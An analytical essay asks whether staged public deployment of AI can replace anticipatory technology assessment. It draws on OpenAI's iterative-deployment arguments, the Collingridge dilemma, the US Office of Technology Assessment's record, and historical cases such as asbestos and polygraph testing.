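# Can staged public deployment substitute for anticipatory technology assessment of AI?

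## Technology assessment, staged deployment and how to compare them

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society, intended to inform decisions before the technology is widespread. It began in the United States in the 1960s, its early subjects included supersonic aircraft and pollution, and many parliaments now have an office or committee for it. Staged deployment is newer and is practised mostly by AI companies. A developer releases a system in steps (by model size, user group or capability) and uses what it learned from the last step to decide the next. OpenAI calls its version "iterative deployment".

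Technology assessment and staged deployment are both ways of learning about a technology's harms while someone can still do something about them, the first through study and the second through use. This raises the question of whether a society that releases AI in careful steps still needs to study its effects beforehand.

### What an assessment contains

A technology assessment of driverless lorries would start with their effects. These might include fewer crashes caused by tired drivers and cheaper freight, but also indirect effects such as less trade for roadside towns. The assessment would then identify who gains, such as hauliers with lower wage bills, and who loses, such as drivers put out of work. Finally, it would set out policy options, such as licensing each route, funding retraining or taking no action, with the likely consequences of each. The legislature or agency that asked for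 the study would choose between them.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why innovation tends to move faster than regulation. The benefits of an innovation are usually expected, concrete and immediate, and they go to particular people, who will push for them. The harms are more often unexpected, delayed and spread thinly over everyone. The article also says that formal assessment has rarely informed collective decisions in advance, and has often turned to easier questions or become just a procedural requirement. A fair comparison therefore sets staged deployment against assessment as institutions have actually practised it, including its failures.

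### Forms of staged deployment

A developer can train a family of models and publish the smaller ones first, as OpenAI did with the text generator GPT-2 in 2019. It can also keep a model on its own computers and let customers send requests to it over the internet through an application programming interface (API). In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) said it chose an API for GPT-3 in 2020 because sales would help pay for its research and because it could respond to misuse by adjusting access, which is impossible once people have downloaded a model.

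A developer can also release a model more narrowly, to chosen users. For example, it might give a strong model to the operators of power grids or hospitals first, so they can repair their defences. OpenAI compared this with security researchers' custom of keeping a software flaw secret until the software's owner has had time to fix it.

After releasing an AI system to everyone, the developer can still change or withdraw it if it is a public product such as ChatGPT, but not if it is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

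These forms all stage the release of a single system or family. OpenAI also uses "iterative deployment" more loosely, to mean releasing a series of models, each more capable than the last. ChatGPT counts in this sense even though it went to the whole public at once, because a stronger model was to follow. Iterative deployment can therefore increase capability gradually without expanding access gradually.

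### OpenAI's argument and what it depends on

In 2023 OpenAI set out its plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It argued that society should learn by using less powerful versions first, to minimize "one shot to get it right" situations. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) described a change in the company's view of technical progress. The company had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump, in which case the only way to practice would be to treat today's weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. It now expected a series of increasingly useful systems, in which the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. The argument has four premises, each with its own condition.

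One argument for staged deployment is that laboratories cannot foresee all uses. OpenAI holds that no amount of testing will predict every way people use or abuse its models, and it added in its 2023 plan that most expert predictions had been wrong so far. The claim about laboratories is hard to dispute, but it counts against technology assessment only if people outside the laboratory would have missed the same harms. Fraud investigators and headteachers know things about misuse that no laboratory test covers, and assessors can ask them.

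OpenAI next claims that real use reveals what testing missed. A good example is its work with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hacking groups that were using its models, which would have been impossible if the groups had been running downloaded copies. For the claim to hold in general, harms must appear early, where someone is looking, and in a form that people can trace to the AI. Hackers' requests on a company's own servers meet these conditions, but a slow loss of writing skill among pupils, if it occurred, would leave little evidence in the logs. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, warn that AI's part in causing a harm is often indirect and diffuse, far more so than that of smoking or climate change. Lessons from one model may also fail to apply to the next, and OpenAI itself describes insights from earlier models as "useful but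 not definitive" for later ones.

The 2023 plan also says that a gradual transition gives "people, policymakers, and institutions time to understand what's happening" and to put regulation in place. Fortune (2023) quoted a similar remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that regulation would be critical and would "take time to figure out". This works only if the gap between steps is longer than institutions need to respond. Altman said on television in December 2025 that the rate of change worried him and that the world had never adopted a technology so fast (Fortune, 2025). In *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball (2026), who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI but was giving his own views, expects a succession of urgent, overlapping problems, with much of AI policy made "amid this clamor". If he is right, institutions will not finish responding to one step before the next arrives.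 But these are impressions, and only the record of actual responses can test them.

The last premise is that the early stakes are low. OpenAI wanted people to work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low", which requires that society be able to absorb and recover from the worst result of the current step. Whether or not this premise held in 2023, it no longer does, at least in cybersecurity. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced Astra, the company's first model at the "Critical" cybersecurity level of its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to rate dangerous capabilities. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

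In its 2023 plan, OpenAI conceded that the balance of benefit and harm could shift, and said it would then "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". By 2025 it was listing alternatives for such a case: testing in secure settings, giving access only to trusted users, or releasing tools developed by an AI without releasing the AI itself.

Altman has since added a value judgement to these claims of fact. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reported his view that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and for people's agency. He would not give up those gains for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse, but he made an exception for the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI. To apply that exception, somebody has to assess before a release whether its possible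 harms belong with the scams or with the loss of control. His view also raises the question of who should accept the harms, since the victim of a scam may have had no share in the benefits.

OpenAI tests models before release and does not propose to rely on deployment alone. In November 2026, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Later that month, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But the advance study is uneven. The Preparedness Framework, as OpenAI described it in 2024, covered cybersecurity, autonomous operation, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but not employment. The 2023 plan listed job displacement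 among the questions for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". Deployment comes closest to standing in for technology assessment on ordinary social effects like this one.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty behind both approaches in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young and easy to change, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but by the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the motor car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could have easily altered the car's design and use, but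 nobody could foresee leaded petrol or smog. Today the harms are well known, but so much else depends on the car that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge called this growing dependence entrenchment.

Collingridge thought it hopeless to seek better forecasts of a technology's effects. He argued that people who decide about a young technology do so in ignorance, without even a full list of what might happen, let alone the odds. They should therefore prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can undo that damage fast. In practice this favours small units over large ones, low fixed costs, and keeping several options open. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he looked for: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure.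 He applied them to nuclear power and the US space shuttle, among other cases.

Staged deployment of a hosted model resembles Collingridge's advice put into practice while the model is in limited use. The resemblance weakens as schools and businesses build their work around the model, because the developer can still switch off the software but cannot easily restore the old ways of working. An open-weight release is close to the opposite of what he recommended. Collingridge also wanted learning by trial and error to involve competing interest groups that share power, each with a veto. A company that decides by itself when to move to the next stage still learns by trial and error, but it gives those groups no veto.

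The most serious reply comes from Croy. Collingridge admitted that correctable technologies cost more, because someone must pay for monitoring, spare options and slower development. To decide how much to spend on these, a developer must predict how frequent and how severe the mistakes will be, which is the kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. Nobody in 1908 could have set a budget for monitoring smog. Collingridge held that one can judge flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world. Croy answers that people build technologies to get more out of them than they put in, and that nobody can judge that balance without looking at the world. Croy thinks prediction comes in degrees. Forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than anyone in 1908 could say about the petrol car. Where knowledge is thin, he would keep some correctable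 options among those under development.

Croy's objection seems right, and it applies directly to AI. A developer deciding whether to release a system to ten trusted users or to ten million people needs some idea of what could go wrong.

Some kinds of risk are easier to foresee than others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews several decades of mainly environmental and safety regulation and finds Collingridge's dilemma real but less disabling than he supposed. Regulators have done well where a new technology causes harm by a familiar mechanism, since even a disruptive invention does not change the underlying chemistry, and where they could build precaution into equipment and routine, as in civil aviation. They have struggled with risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and with capabilities that are diffuse and weakly defined. General-purpose AI models, which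 can do many different tasks and go into many products, seem to belong with the difficult cases, though some of their harms are familiar, such as email fraud, which existed before language models.

### What a substitute would have to do

To substitute for technology assessment, staged deployment would have to do the same three things: identify harms, allow time to respond and inform decisions. Doing one does not guarantee the others. A company might detect a harm and tell no one, or hold back a model for six months while no public body acts.

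Developers stress above all that staged deployment buys time, which society can use to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues define societal adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, taking as given that the capability exists and how far it has spread. Suppose criminals use a model to write fraudulent emails, each tailored to one employee of an arms manufacturer. Without any change to the model, the company can hide its staff's contact details so that such attacks are harder to attempt (avoidance), train staff to recognise the emails (defence), and plant false documents among the real ones so that a successful theft is worth less (remedy).

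Bernardi and colleagues describe societal adaptation as a repeating cycle in which society identifies and forecasts risks, works out possible responses, carries them out and measures whether they help. They class staged release as a way to control who gets a capability, not as adaptation, and recommend it because it gives everyone else more time to go through the cycle. Forecasting is part of the first step, so the extra time is more useful to a society that already has some idea of what to prepare for. Society can also waste that time. It took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking, and Bernardi and colleagues list too little shared understanding, weak institutions and poor coordination between countries as obstacles to adaptation.

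Rivals can also cut the time short, because a developer's caution delays the spread of a capability only until someone else releases it. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020; two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

### Four measures

Four measures allow a case-by-case comparison of the approaches. Lead time is the time from a usable warning, or a first limited release, until the harm or capability is widespread. Response time is the time from the first clear evidence of a harm to a change in rules, products or practice. Accuracy is how closely the harms that people foresaw or detected match those that occurred, counting both missed harms and false alarms. Influence is a traceable effect on a law, rule, budget or release decision.

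An invented case shows how they work. A company develops a service that can copy any voice from a short recording.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2030 | A parliamentary office publishes an assessment warning of five harms, including telephone fraud against banks |
| September 2030 | The company gives the service to 20 call centres |
| January 2031 | The company opens it to the public |
| April 2031 | Bank records give the first clear evidence of fraud with copied voices |
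| October 2031 | The fraud is widespread |
| June 2032 | The banking regulator forbids voice as the only proof of identity, and cites the assessment |

The assessment had a lead time of 19 months, and the limited release had one of 13 months. The 13-month figure overstates how much warning the release gave, because nobody had any evidence of fraud for the first seven months. Response time was 14 months, from April 2031 to June 2032, so the rule came eight months after the fraud was widespread.

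To compare accuracy, suppose that three of the five harms the assessment predicted occurred: the fraud, lost work for voice actors, and fake recordings of politicians. Suppose also that children telephoned their schools in a parent's voice to get the day off, which the assessors had not foreseen. The assessors then predicted three of the four harms that occurred and raised two false alarms. The call-centre trial might have revealed none of the four, since its users had no reason to defraud a bank or skip school. A small first group is safer partly because it differs from the public, but that difference can also make it a poor guide to what the public will do.

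The regulator's citation shows that the assessment influenced the rule. Resemblance between the rule and the assessors' advice would not show this, because the regulator might have reached the same rule from the bank records alone.

The comparison still requires some judgement. A warning is usable only if it describes a harm specifically enough to act on and reaches someone with the power to act; "AI may be misused" is too vague. Accuracy is also hard to judge, because a warning that prevents the harm it predicted can look like a false alarm. If the banks had read the assessment in 2030 and dropped voice identification at once, for example, the fraud might never have happened.

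Well-documented cases are also not a random sample. People write histories of warnings that were ignored and came true, and companies publicise the releases they are proud of or the incidents they can no longer keep private. Harms that nobody connected with a technology go unrecorded, as do many that somebody quietly prevented. The best-recorded cases, from the US Office of Technology Assessment (1972–1995) to the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model in 2026, can show how each approach works and where it fails, but counting the successes among them would be a poor way to estimate how often either approach succeeds.

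## The US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

The US Congress created its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. OTA produced about 750 publications, on subjects from generic drugs to nuclear waste, and several European parliaments set up similar offices. Enough time has passed to compare some of its reports' warnings with later events.

### Why Congress created it

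In the 1960s Congress voted on growing science budgets, and many of the experts who advised it worked for the executive agencies requesting the money. Representative Charles Mosher complained to the House in 1972 that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by those agencies. Kunkle (1995) concluded in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* that the wish for independent advice was the most important reason for founding OTA. Emilio Daddario, who chaired the House subcommittee on science, also wanted Congress to anticipate the side effects of technology, especially on the environment.

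The 1972 act made it OTA's basic function to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* lists the duties that followed: identifying existing or probable effects, working out causes where it could, comparing alternative ways of reaching the same goal, and pointing out where more research was needed.

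Some witnesses thought technology assessment was impossible. The economist Larry Ruff told Daddario's subcommittee that human societies were too complex for any committee to determine the effects of technology, even past technology. He said Congress would do better to charge polluters a fee. Other critics feared regulation in disguise and called the idea "technology arrestment". Daddario answered that OTA would provide information, not regulate. The House then amended the bill so that only members of Congress would sit on the governing board, and passed it 256 to 118.

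That control shaped what OTA could do. Daddario had imagined a body that would watch for trouble and alert Congress, with outside scientists helping to choose the subjects. But the board approved the first study, on generic drugs, without waiting a month for the outside advisers to meet. OTA's second director, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of priorities. Peter Blair, a former assistant director, recalled in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that the committee chairs on the board saw the list as a threat to the studies they wanted. Peterson left after about a year. By Kunkle's account, OTA had become a source of advice on demand. It could still look ahead, but usually only at subjects that some committee had already noticed.

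### How an assessment worked

A House subcommittee on civil liberties and the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs requested OTA's 1985 study of electronic surveillance. When OTA received a request, staff generally first checked whether it had the resources, whether it could contribute anything useful and whether interest was broad and bipartisan. The director then submitted a proposal to OTA's board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, which decided whether to go ahead.

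OTA next assembled an advisory panel. The panel for the surveillance study had twenty members, including a retired IBM employee, a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union, a library director and several professors. According to *The Assessment Process*, OTA's description of its methods, such panels met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. OTA did not ask the members to agree, and it kept responsibility for the conclusions.

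The staff then sent a questionnaire to federal agencies, commissioned papers from contractors and held a workshop with FBI officials, defence lawyers and civil libertarians. Of the 142 parts of government that replied, 35 were using or planning to use surveillance technology, and six of those listed the monitoring or interception of email. The advisory panel, the Justice Department and readers from industry and civil liberties groups reviewed the draft.

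OTA published the result in October 1985 as *Electronic Surveillance and Civil Liberties*. The report gave Congress options but recommended none of them. Congress could leave the matter to the courts, extend the wiretap law to new kinds of communication, or set up a board to oversee government databases. OTA described the likely consequences of several of these options. Blair said that OTA had recommended a policy only once, in its first assessment, and had concluded that doing so was probably a mistake.

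A full assessment normally took one to two years. OTA had a staff of about 200, some on temporary appointments, and its annual budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. According to its *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996), OTA had 30 to 60 projects under way at a time and started about 20 a year. Its 750 publications include background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings, so far fewer were full assessments.

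### Electronic surveillance and the 1986 privacy act

In 1985 American law protected a sealed letter and an ordinary telephone call, but it was unclear whether it protected an email. The 1968 wiretap law covered only communications that a person could hear. The Office of Technology Assessment identified five points at which someone could intercept an email: in the sender's computer, during transmission, in the recipient's mailbox, when a company printed the message for delivery by post, and in the copies the email company kept. The law offered little or no protection at most of these points.

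OTA also looked further ahead and correctly predicted two changes in telephone surveillance. Mobile phone companies could already tell roughly where a caller was, because each call passed through a local "cell". OTA expected the cells to shrink as mobile phones became popular, which would make tracking more precise. It also warned that telephone companies' records of who had called whom were becoming more valuable to investigators, because investigators could now cross-reference them.

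Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act in October 1986, about a decade before email was common in American homes. The act extended the wiretap law to email and other data, protected stored messages and set rules for devices that record the numbers a person dials.

OTA's study gave Congress evidence for a bill that had already been introduced. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986), the official report on the bill, quotes OTA's finding that the protections for email were "weak, ambiguous, or non-existent", and its comparison of email with first-class post follows OTA's wording closely. But the committee traced the legislation to a letter that Senator Patrick Leahy sent to the Attorney General in 1984. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing that September, and Leahy and Representative Robert Kastenmeier introduced identical bills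 on 19 September 1985, the month before OTA published its study. OTA may have done more in private, since Kastenmeier chaired the subcommittee that had requested the study, but the committee's history of the bill does not mention any earlier contribution.

OTA and Congress both underestimated how much people would store. OTA described the email companies' copies as administrative records, kept for billing or in case a customer lost a message, and the Senate committee expected companies to keep them for about three months. A lawyer quoted in ITPro's *What is the Electronic Communications and Privacy Act?* said that internet companies now hold "exponentially more personal content" than they did in 1986, including most people's private emails and documents. Congress also did not act on some of what OTA had foreseen. OTA had suggested requiring a court order for mobile phone companies' location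 records. The Supreme Court did not hold that police generally need a warrant for them until *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018, 33 years after OTA's suggestion.

### Polygraph testing

A polygraph records a person's physical reactions, such as changes in breathing and pulse, while an examiner asks questions and judges from the reactions whether the person is lying. In February 1983 a House committee asked OTA how well this works. The next month President Reagan authorised federal agencies investigating leaks to require employees to take polygraph tests, and in October his administration extended the policy to routine screening of staff with access to highly classified information. OTA published *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* in November 1983, nine months after the request.

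The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) found ten acceptable field studies of polygraphs in criminal investigations. On average, examiners correctly identified 86 per cent of guilty people but judged 19 per cent of innocent people to be lying. The rate for innocent people ranged from zero to 75 per cent across the studies. OTA found almost no relevant research on screening employees, the use that the administration wanted to expand.

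OTA also showed why screening would be harder than investigating a crime. In its hypothetical example, one employee in 1,000 is leaking secrets and the polygraph is right 95 per cent of the time. The test would probably flag the leaker, but it would also flag about 50 of the 999 innocent employees, so only about 2 per cent of those flagged would be guilty. Even a test that was right 99 per cent of the time would flag about ten innocent people for each guilty one. OTA noted that agencies could use other checks to catch some of these mistakes.

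In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which restricted private employers but exempted the federal government, whose plans were the reason for OTA's study. Private employers had their own stake in the question, and a hotel chain and the jewellery trade were among those who testified when Congress considered an earlier version in 1985 (testimony reprinted in American Polygraph Association, 1985). OTA's findings may have helped the bill's supporters, but the act came five years later and dealt with a different subject, so its timing is weak evidence that OTA influenced it.

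Congress later did the opposite of what OTA's findings on government screening implied. In 1999 it ordered the Department of Energy to give polygraph tests to staff with access to sensitive information, and by the following year the programme covered about 20,000 people (Congressional Research Service, 2003). After employees at nuclear weapons laboratories protested, Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence. The Academy reported in 2002 and, like OTA, doubted the validity of polygraphs for screening. In October 2006 the department stopped using them to screen applicants and staff without a specific cause, and described its new rules as more in line with the Academy's advice (Congressional Research Service, 2007). OTA had reached a similar conclusion 23 years before this change, but the documented influence on it was the Academy's report.

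OTA's study also covered only the scientific validity of polygraph tests, because that was all the committee had asked about. It left out privacy, ethics, constitutional questions and whether the tests were useful in other ways. The last omission mattered because the National Security Agency said it valued polygraphs mainly for what people admitted before or after the test, and a polygraph could help extract admissions even if it were poor at detecting lies.

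### Missile defence and electricity

In 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a planned shield against ballistic missiles. OTA published a background paper on it by Ashton Carter, a future Secretary of Defense, in 1984, and critical assessments in 1985 and 1988. Blair told Statecraft that the 1984 paper was only about whether the system would work, and that the evidence was "pretty clear" that it would not in the form first proposed. Carter and OTA were right, since the United States never built a shield that could stop a large Soviet attack. But it is easier to judge whether a weapon will work than to predict how millions of people will use a new product.

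The reports affected OTA's reputation more visibly than missile policy. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the programme and questioned the accuracy of Carter's work. OTA's director had three analysts review the paper. They advised him not to withdraw it, but Heritage objected that they too were unsympathetic to missile defence. The administration also accused OTA of exposing defence secrets, but according to Kunkle the charge did not hold up. Kunkle thought OTA largely avoided contentious subjects afterwards, though the 1988 assessment was an exception.

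Blair gave a more favourable example from the 1980s, when Congress was considering whether to allow more competition in the electricity industry. Many power companies warned that the system would collapse. OTA found that competition was technically workable if the government introduced it carefully. Congress did open the industry to more competition, and Blair remembered the chairman of the responsible House committee as particularly grateful. However, Blair had run OTA's energy programme, so he was not a neutral judge. The forecast is also hard to test, because OTA's defenders could blame any later failure on the government for not introducing competition carefully enough.

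### Has anyone scored OTA's forecasts?

The best-known work on OTA mostly examines how Congress used it, not how often it was right. Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* examines how OTA's place in Congress affected its experts' strategies. The Congressional Research Service reviewed complaints about speed, cost, bias and duplication, but did not count how many of OTA's forecasts were right or wrong.

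Claims by OTA's supporters about its foresight are hard to use as evidence. Representative Amo Houghton, the Republican who chaired its board in 1995, said in a farewell statement that OTA's studies between 1985 and 1990 had made clear that centrally planned economies would inevitably collapse. He said this after the collapse and did not list any failed predictions.

A warning from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is also hard to check if the technology was never built. OTA's *Technology Assessment in Business and Government* (1977) reproduces a newspaper editorial that praised the office for raising the alarm about offshore oil drilling, supertanker ports and floating nuclear power plants. American companies went on to drill for oil offshore, but no American utility built a floating nuclear plant, so that part of the warning was neither confirmed nor refuted. Much of OTA's work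 would be just as hard to check, because it usually described what might follow from each of several policies, and Congress could adopt only one.

A report for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, also criticized OTA for identifying ethical and social effects inconsistently and for missing effects that arise when apparently unrelated technologies interact. If the report is right, OTA's method was weakest on the kind of effect that matters most for general-purpose technologies.

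### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both houses of Congress in the 1994 elections and promised to shrink government, starting with Congress itself. They ended OTA's funding the following year. Critics of the Republicans and critics of OTA have argued about the reasons ever since.

One complaint was that OTA was too slow. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, said that its reports too often "came well after the decisions had been made". OTA's defenders replied that staff also gave briefings, testimony and short papers while a study was in progress. During the debate over the Clean Air Act, for example, committee staff from both parties asked OTA to model how particular provisions would affect individual states. OTA could also work quickly on a narrow question, as it did in the polygraph study. But the complaint had some merit for full assessments,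 because each Congress lasts two years and a study that took that long might reach different members from those who had asked for it.

Another complaint was that other bodies could do the same work. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the bill in the House, agreed that OTA had "done a good job" but thought that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, could take over. Senator Daniel Inouye answered that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that the research service was busy with members' requests. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, later made a similar point about the National Academies, which usually try to agree on a recommendation, whereas many members of Congress want to know their options and choose for themselves.

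Critics also thought OTA was biased towards the Democrats. Its board had equal numbers from each party, and Houghton, a Republican, led the campaign to save it. Even the Heritage Foundation praised OTA's careful quality control, in the same 1984 paper in which it attacked the missile defence study. Still, Democrats controlled the House for almost all of the time OTA existed, and committee chairs could decide what to ask, so the choice of questions could reflect the party's priorities even when the studies were fair.

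Blair did not think the missile defence dispute was the main cause. He thought OTA had too few supporters, because a third of the new Congress had just arrived and hardly knew what it was, and it worked mostly for committee leaders. Closing OTA also let the Republicans say they had abolished an entire agency, though it took only about 1 per cent of Congress's own budget. The argument in 1995 was mainly about cost and duplication, and little of it concerned the accuracy of OTA's warnings.

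### Technology assessment in Congress since 1995

Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could revive OTA just by funding it. The House voted in 2019 to give OTA $6 million, but the final budget left the money out. Congress has instead gradually rebuilt some of OTA's work inside GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office. It funded a trial assessment in 2001, and in November 2002 GAO published the resulting report on the use of fingerprints and other biometrics at borders. By April 2020 GAO had published 16 technology assessments, fewer than one a year.

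In 2019 GAO created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140. The team also audits government science programmes and gives Congress technical help, so it is not a direct replacement for OTA. Blair supported housing the work at GAO or in a new office, but said that GAO had not yet matched OTA's peer review or access to outside experts. Congress also has fewer people to read the results. A study by the National Academy of Public Administration found that committee staff fell by 38 per cent between 1981 and 2015.

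An article republished by Bunk, *Tech Policy Could Be Smarter and Less Partisan*, suggests that a surviving OTA could have flagged the risks of generative AI before ChatGPT. It might have, but a committee would probably have had to request the study at the right time. GAO published a technology assessment of AI in March 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, but it covered cybersecurity, automated vehicles, criminal justice and financial services, not chatbots that could write a pupil's essay. GAO began a series of reports on generative AI only after ChatGPT had brought the subject to wide attention. In April 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were already using generative AI, one of these reports examined its effects on people and the environment and found that companies were generally not disclosing how much energy and water their systems used.

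## Early warnings about asbestos and other hazards, and the accuracy of forecasts

Industrial hazards such as asbestos have a longer record than OTA's. Some of the warnings are more than a century old, and researchers have since estimated the deaths. In the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), experts on each hazard dated the first warnings, traced the responses and described the consequences. A second volume in 2013 added more cases and a review of false alarms. The early asbestos warnings came from factory inspectors and doctors, not from a technology assessment, but their history shows what institutions did with them.

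### Asbestos, 1898 to 1999

Mining of asbestos, a heat-resistant fibrous mineral, began at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from it. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter of the 2001 report, traces what followed, mainly in Britain. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of the country's first women factory inspectors, listed asbestos work among four dusty trades that were plainly dangerous to health. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, glass-like particles. The inspectors' annual reports circulated widely among politicians and officials, who ignored Deane's warning and two similar ones in 1909 and 1910.

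In 1899 Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with lung disease. The man said he was the only one still alive of the ten people who had been working in his room when he started. Murray described the case to a government inquiry into industrial diseases in 1906, but said he had heard that factories now took considerable trouble to control dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list, and nobody checked what had happened to the other nine. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked with asbestos textiles.

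Experiments on rats in 1911 gave officials more reason to suspect that asbestos dust was harmful. Britain's Factory Department pressed for ventilation where the work was dustiest, but after inquiries in 1912 and 1917 it found too little evidence to justify further action. By 1918, North American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

The first statistical evidence of harm came in 1930, when two government inspectors, E. R. A. Merewether and C. W. Price, found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers they studied. The disease affected 66 per cent of those with at least 20 years' service and nobody with less than four. The true figures were probably higher, because the inspectors examined only current workers and missed those who had left through illness. In 1931 Britain introduced the world's first controls on asbestos dust, along with medical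 checks and compensation. The rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out people who used the products, such as insulation workers, who were at greater risk. The authorities had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968.

Doctors reported lung cancers among asbestos workers in the 1930s, and Germany began compensating victims in 1943. In Britain the manufacturer Turner Brothers asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its workforce. He found that people with 20 years' exposure had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, and published the result in 1955 although the company's directors tried to suppress it. In 1960 researchers in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare and usually fatal cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. They found that 45 of the patients had earlier been in contact with asbestos, some by playing on waste dumps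 as children. A few months' exposure seemed to be enough to cause the disease.

New British asbestos regulations in 1969 took no account of cancer. The government tightened the limits in the 1980s, decided on a complete ban in 1998 and brought it into force in 1999. The EU adopted its own ban that year and gave member states until 2005 to apply it. Gee and Greenberg estimated that asbestos was likely to cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the EU over the following decades.

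### Lead time and response time

Deane's warning was usable because it named a substance and an injury, suggested how one caused the other, and reached people who could have investigated. By 1930, asbestosis was common among the workers whom the inspectors examined, so the warning gave a lead time of at most 32 years. The lead time was probably shorter, since nobody had counted cases before then. The warning about mesothelioma came about 15 years before asbestos imports into what is now the EU peaked in the mid-1970s, early enough to prevent much of the exposure.

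Response time depends on which evidence counts as clear and which change counts as a response.

| Evidence | Response in Britain | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Deane's warning, 1898 | Dust regulations, 1931 | 33 |
| Survey of asbestos workers, 1930 | Dust regulations, 1931 | 1 |
| Doll's lung cancer study, 1955 | Ban in force, 1999 | 44 |
| South African mesothelioma study, 1960 | Ban in force, 1999 | 39 |

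The response took only a year, but inspectors hardly enforced the resulting rule, so it protected few people. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a Dutch asbestos ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared about 34,000 of the expected 52,600 victims.

Part of the delay arose because asbestos diseases can take 10 to 40 years to appear, and factories usually become less dusty in the meantime. Whenever researchers proved that past conditions had been deadly, manufacturers could say that conditions had since improved, and nobody could test this for another few decades. Healthy survivors also made the risk seem smaller than it was. When Gee visited British plants in the 1980s as a trade union adviser, workers told him about the pensioners who came to the annual party, a group that excluded anyone asbestos had killed.

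Financial incentives also played a part. Turner Brothers' profits peaked at almost £9 million in 1965, while workers, their families and the health service bore most of the cost of the disease. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* also blames scientists who demand very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm.

### Nitrites in bacon

American regulators dealt with a food hazard much faster in the 1970s. Bacon and ham producers add nitrites to prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning. Scientists found that nitrites can react in the body to form nitrosamines, which cause cancer. A ban might have brought botulism back, so in 1978 the US Department of Agriculture ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. It then tested the bacon and gave technical help to plants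 that had trouble complying. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of detectable nitrosamines, according to *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the 2013 report.

Bacon producers had a fix that let them keep selling bacon, whereas a safe substitute for asbestos threatened the companies that mined it. Inspectors could also measure nitrosamines in the meat instead of waiting 20 years for cancers to appear.

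### How common are false alarms?

A government that acts quickly on every warning will sometimes act on a false one. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, a base in New Jersey, caught a new flu virus, and one of them died. The virus was similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford decided in March to vaccinate the whole population, and Congress provided $135 million. One scientific adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Collingridge recommended easily corrected decisions of this kind, but the advisory committee never properly discussed the suggestion.

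Officials suspended the programme over a possible link to a rare neurological disease after about 40 million people had received the vaccine. The feared pandemic never came, but Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate was defensible given what scientists knew at the time.

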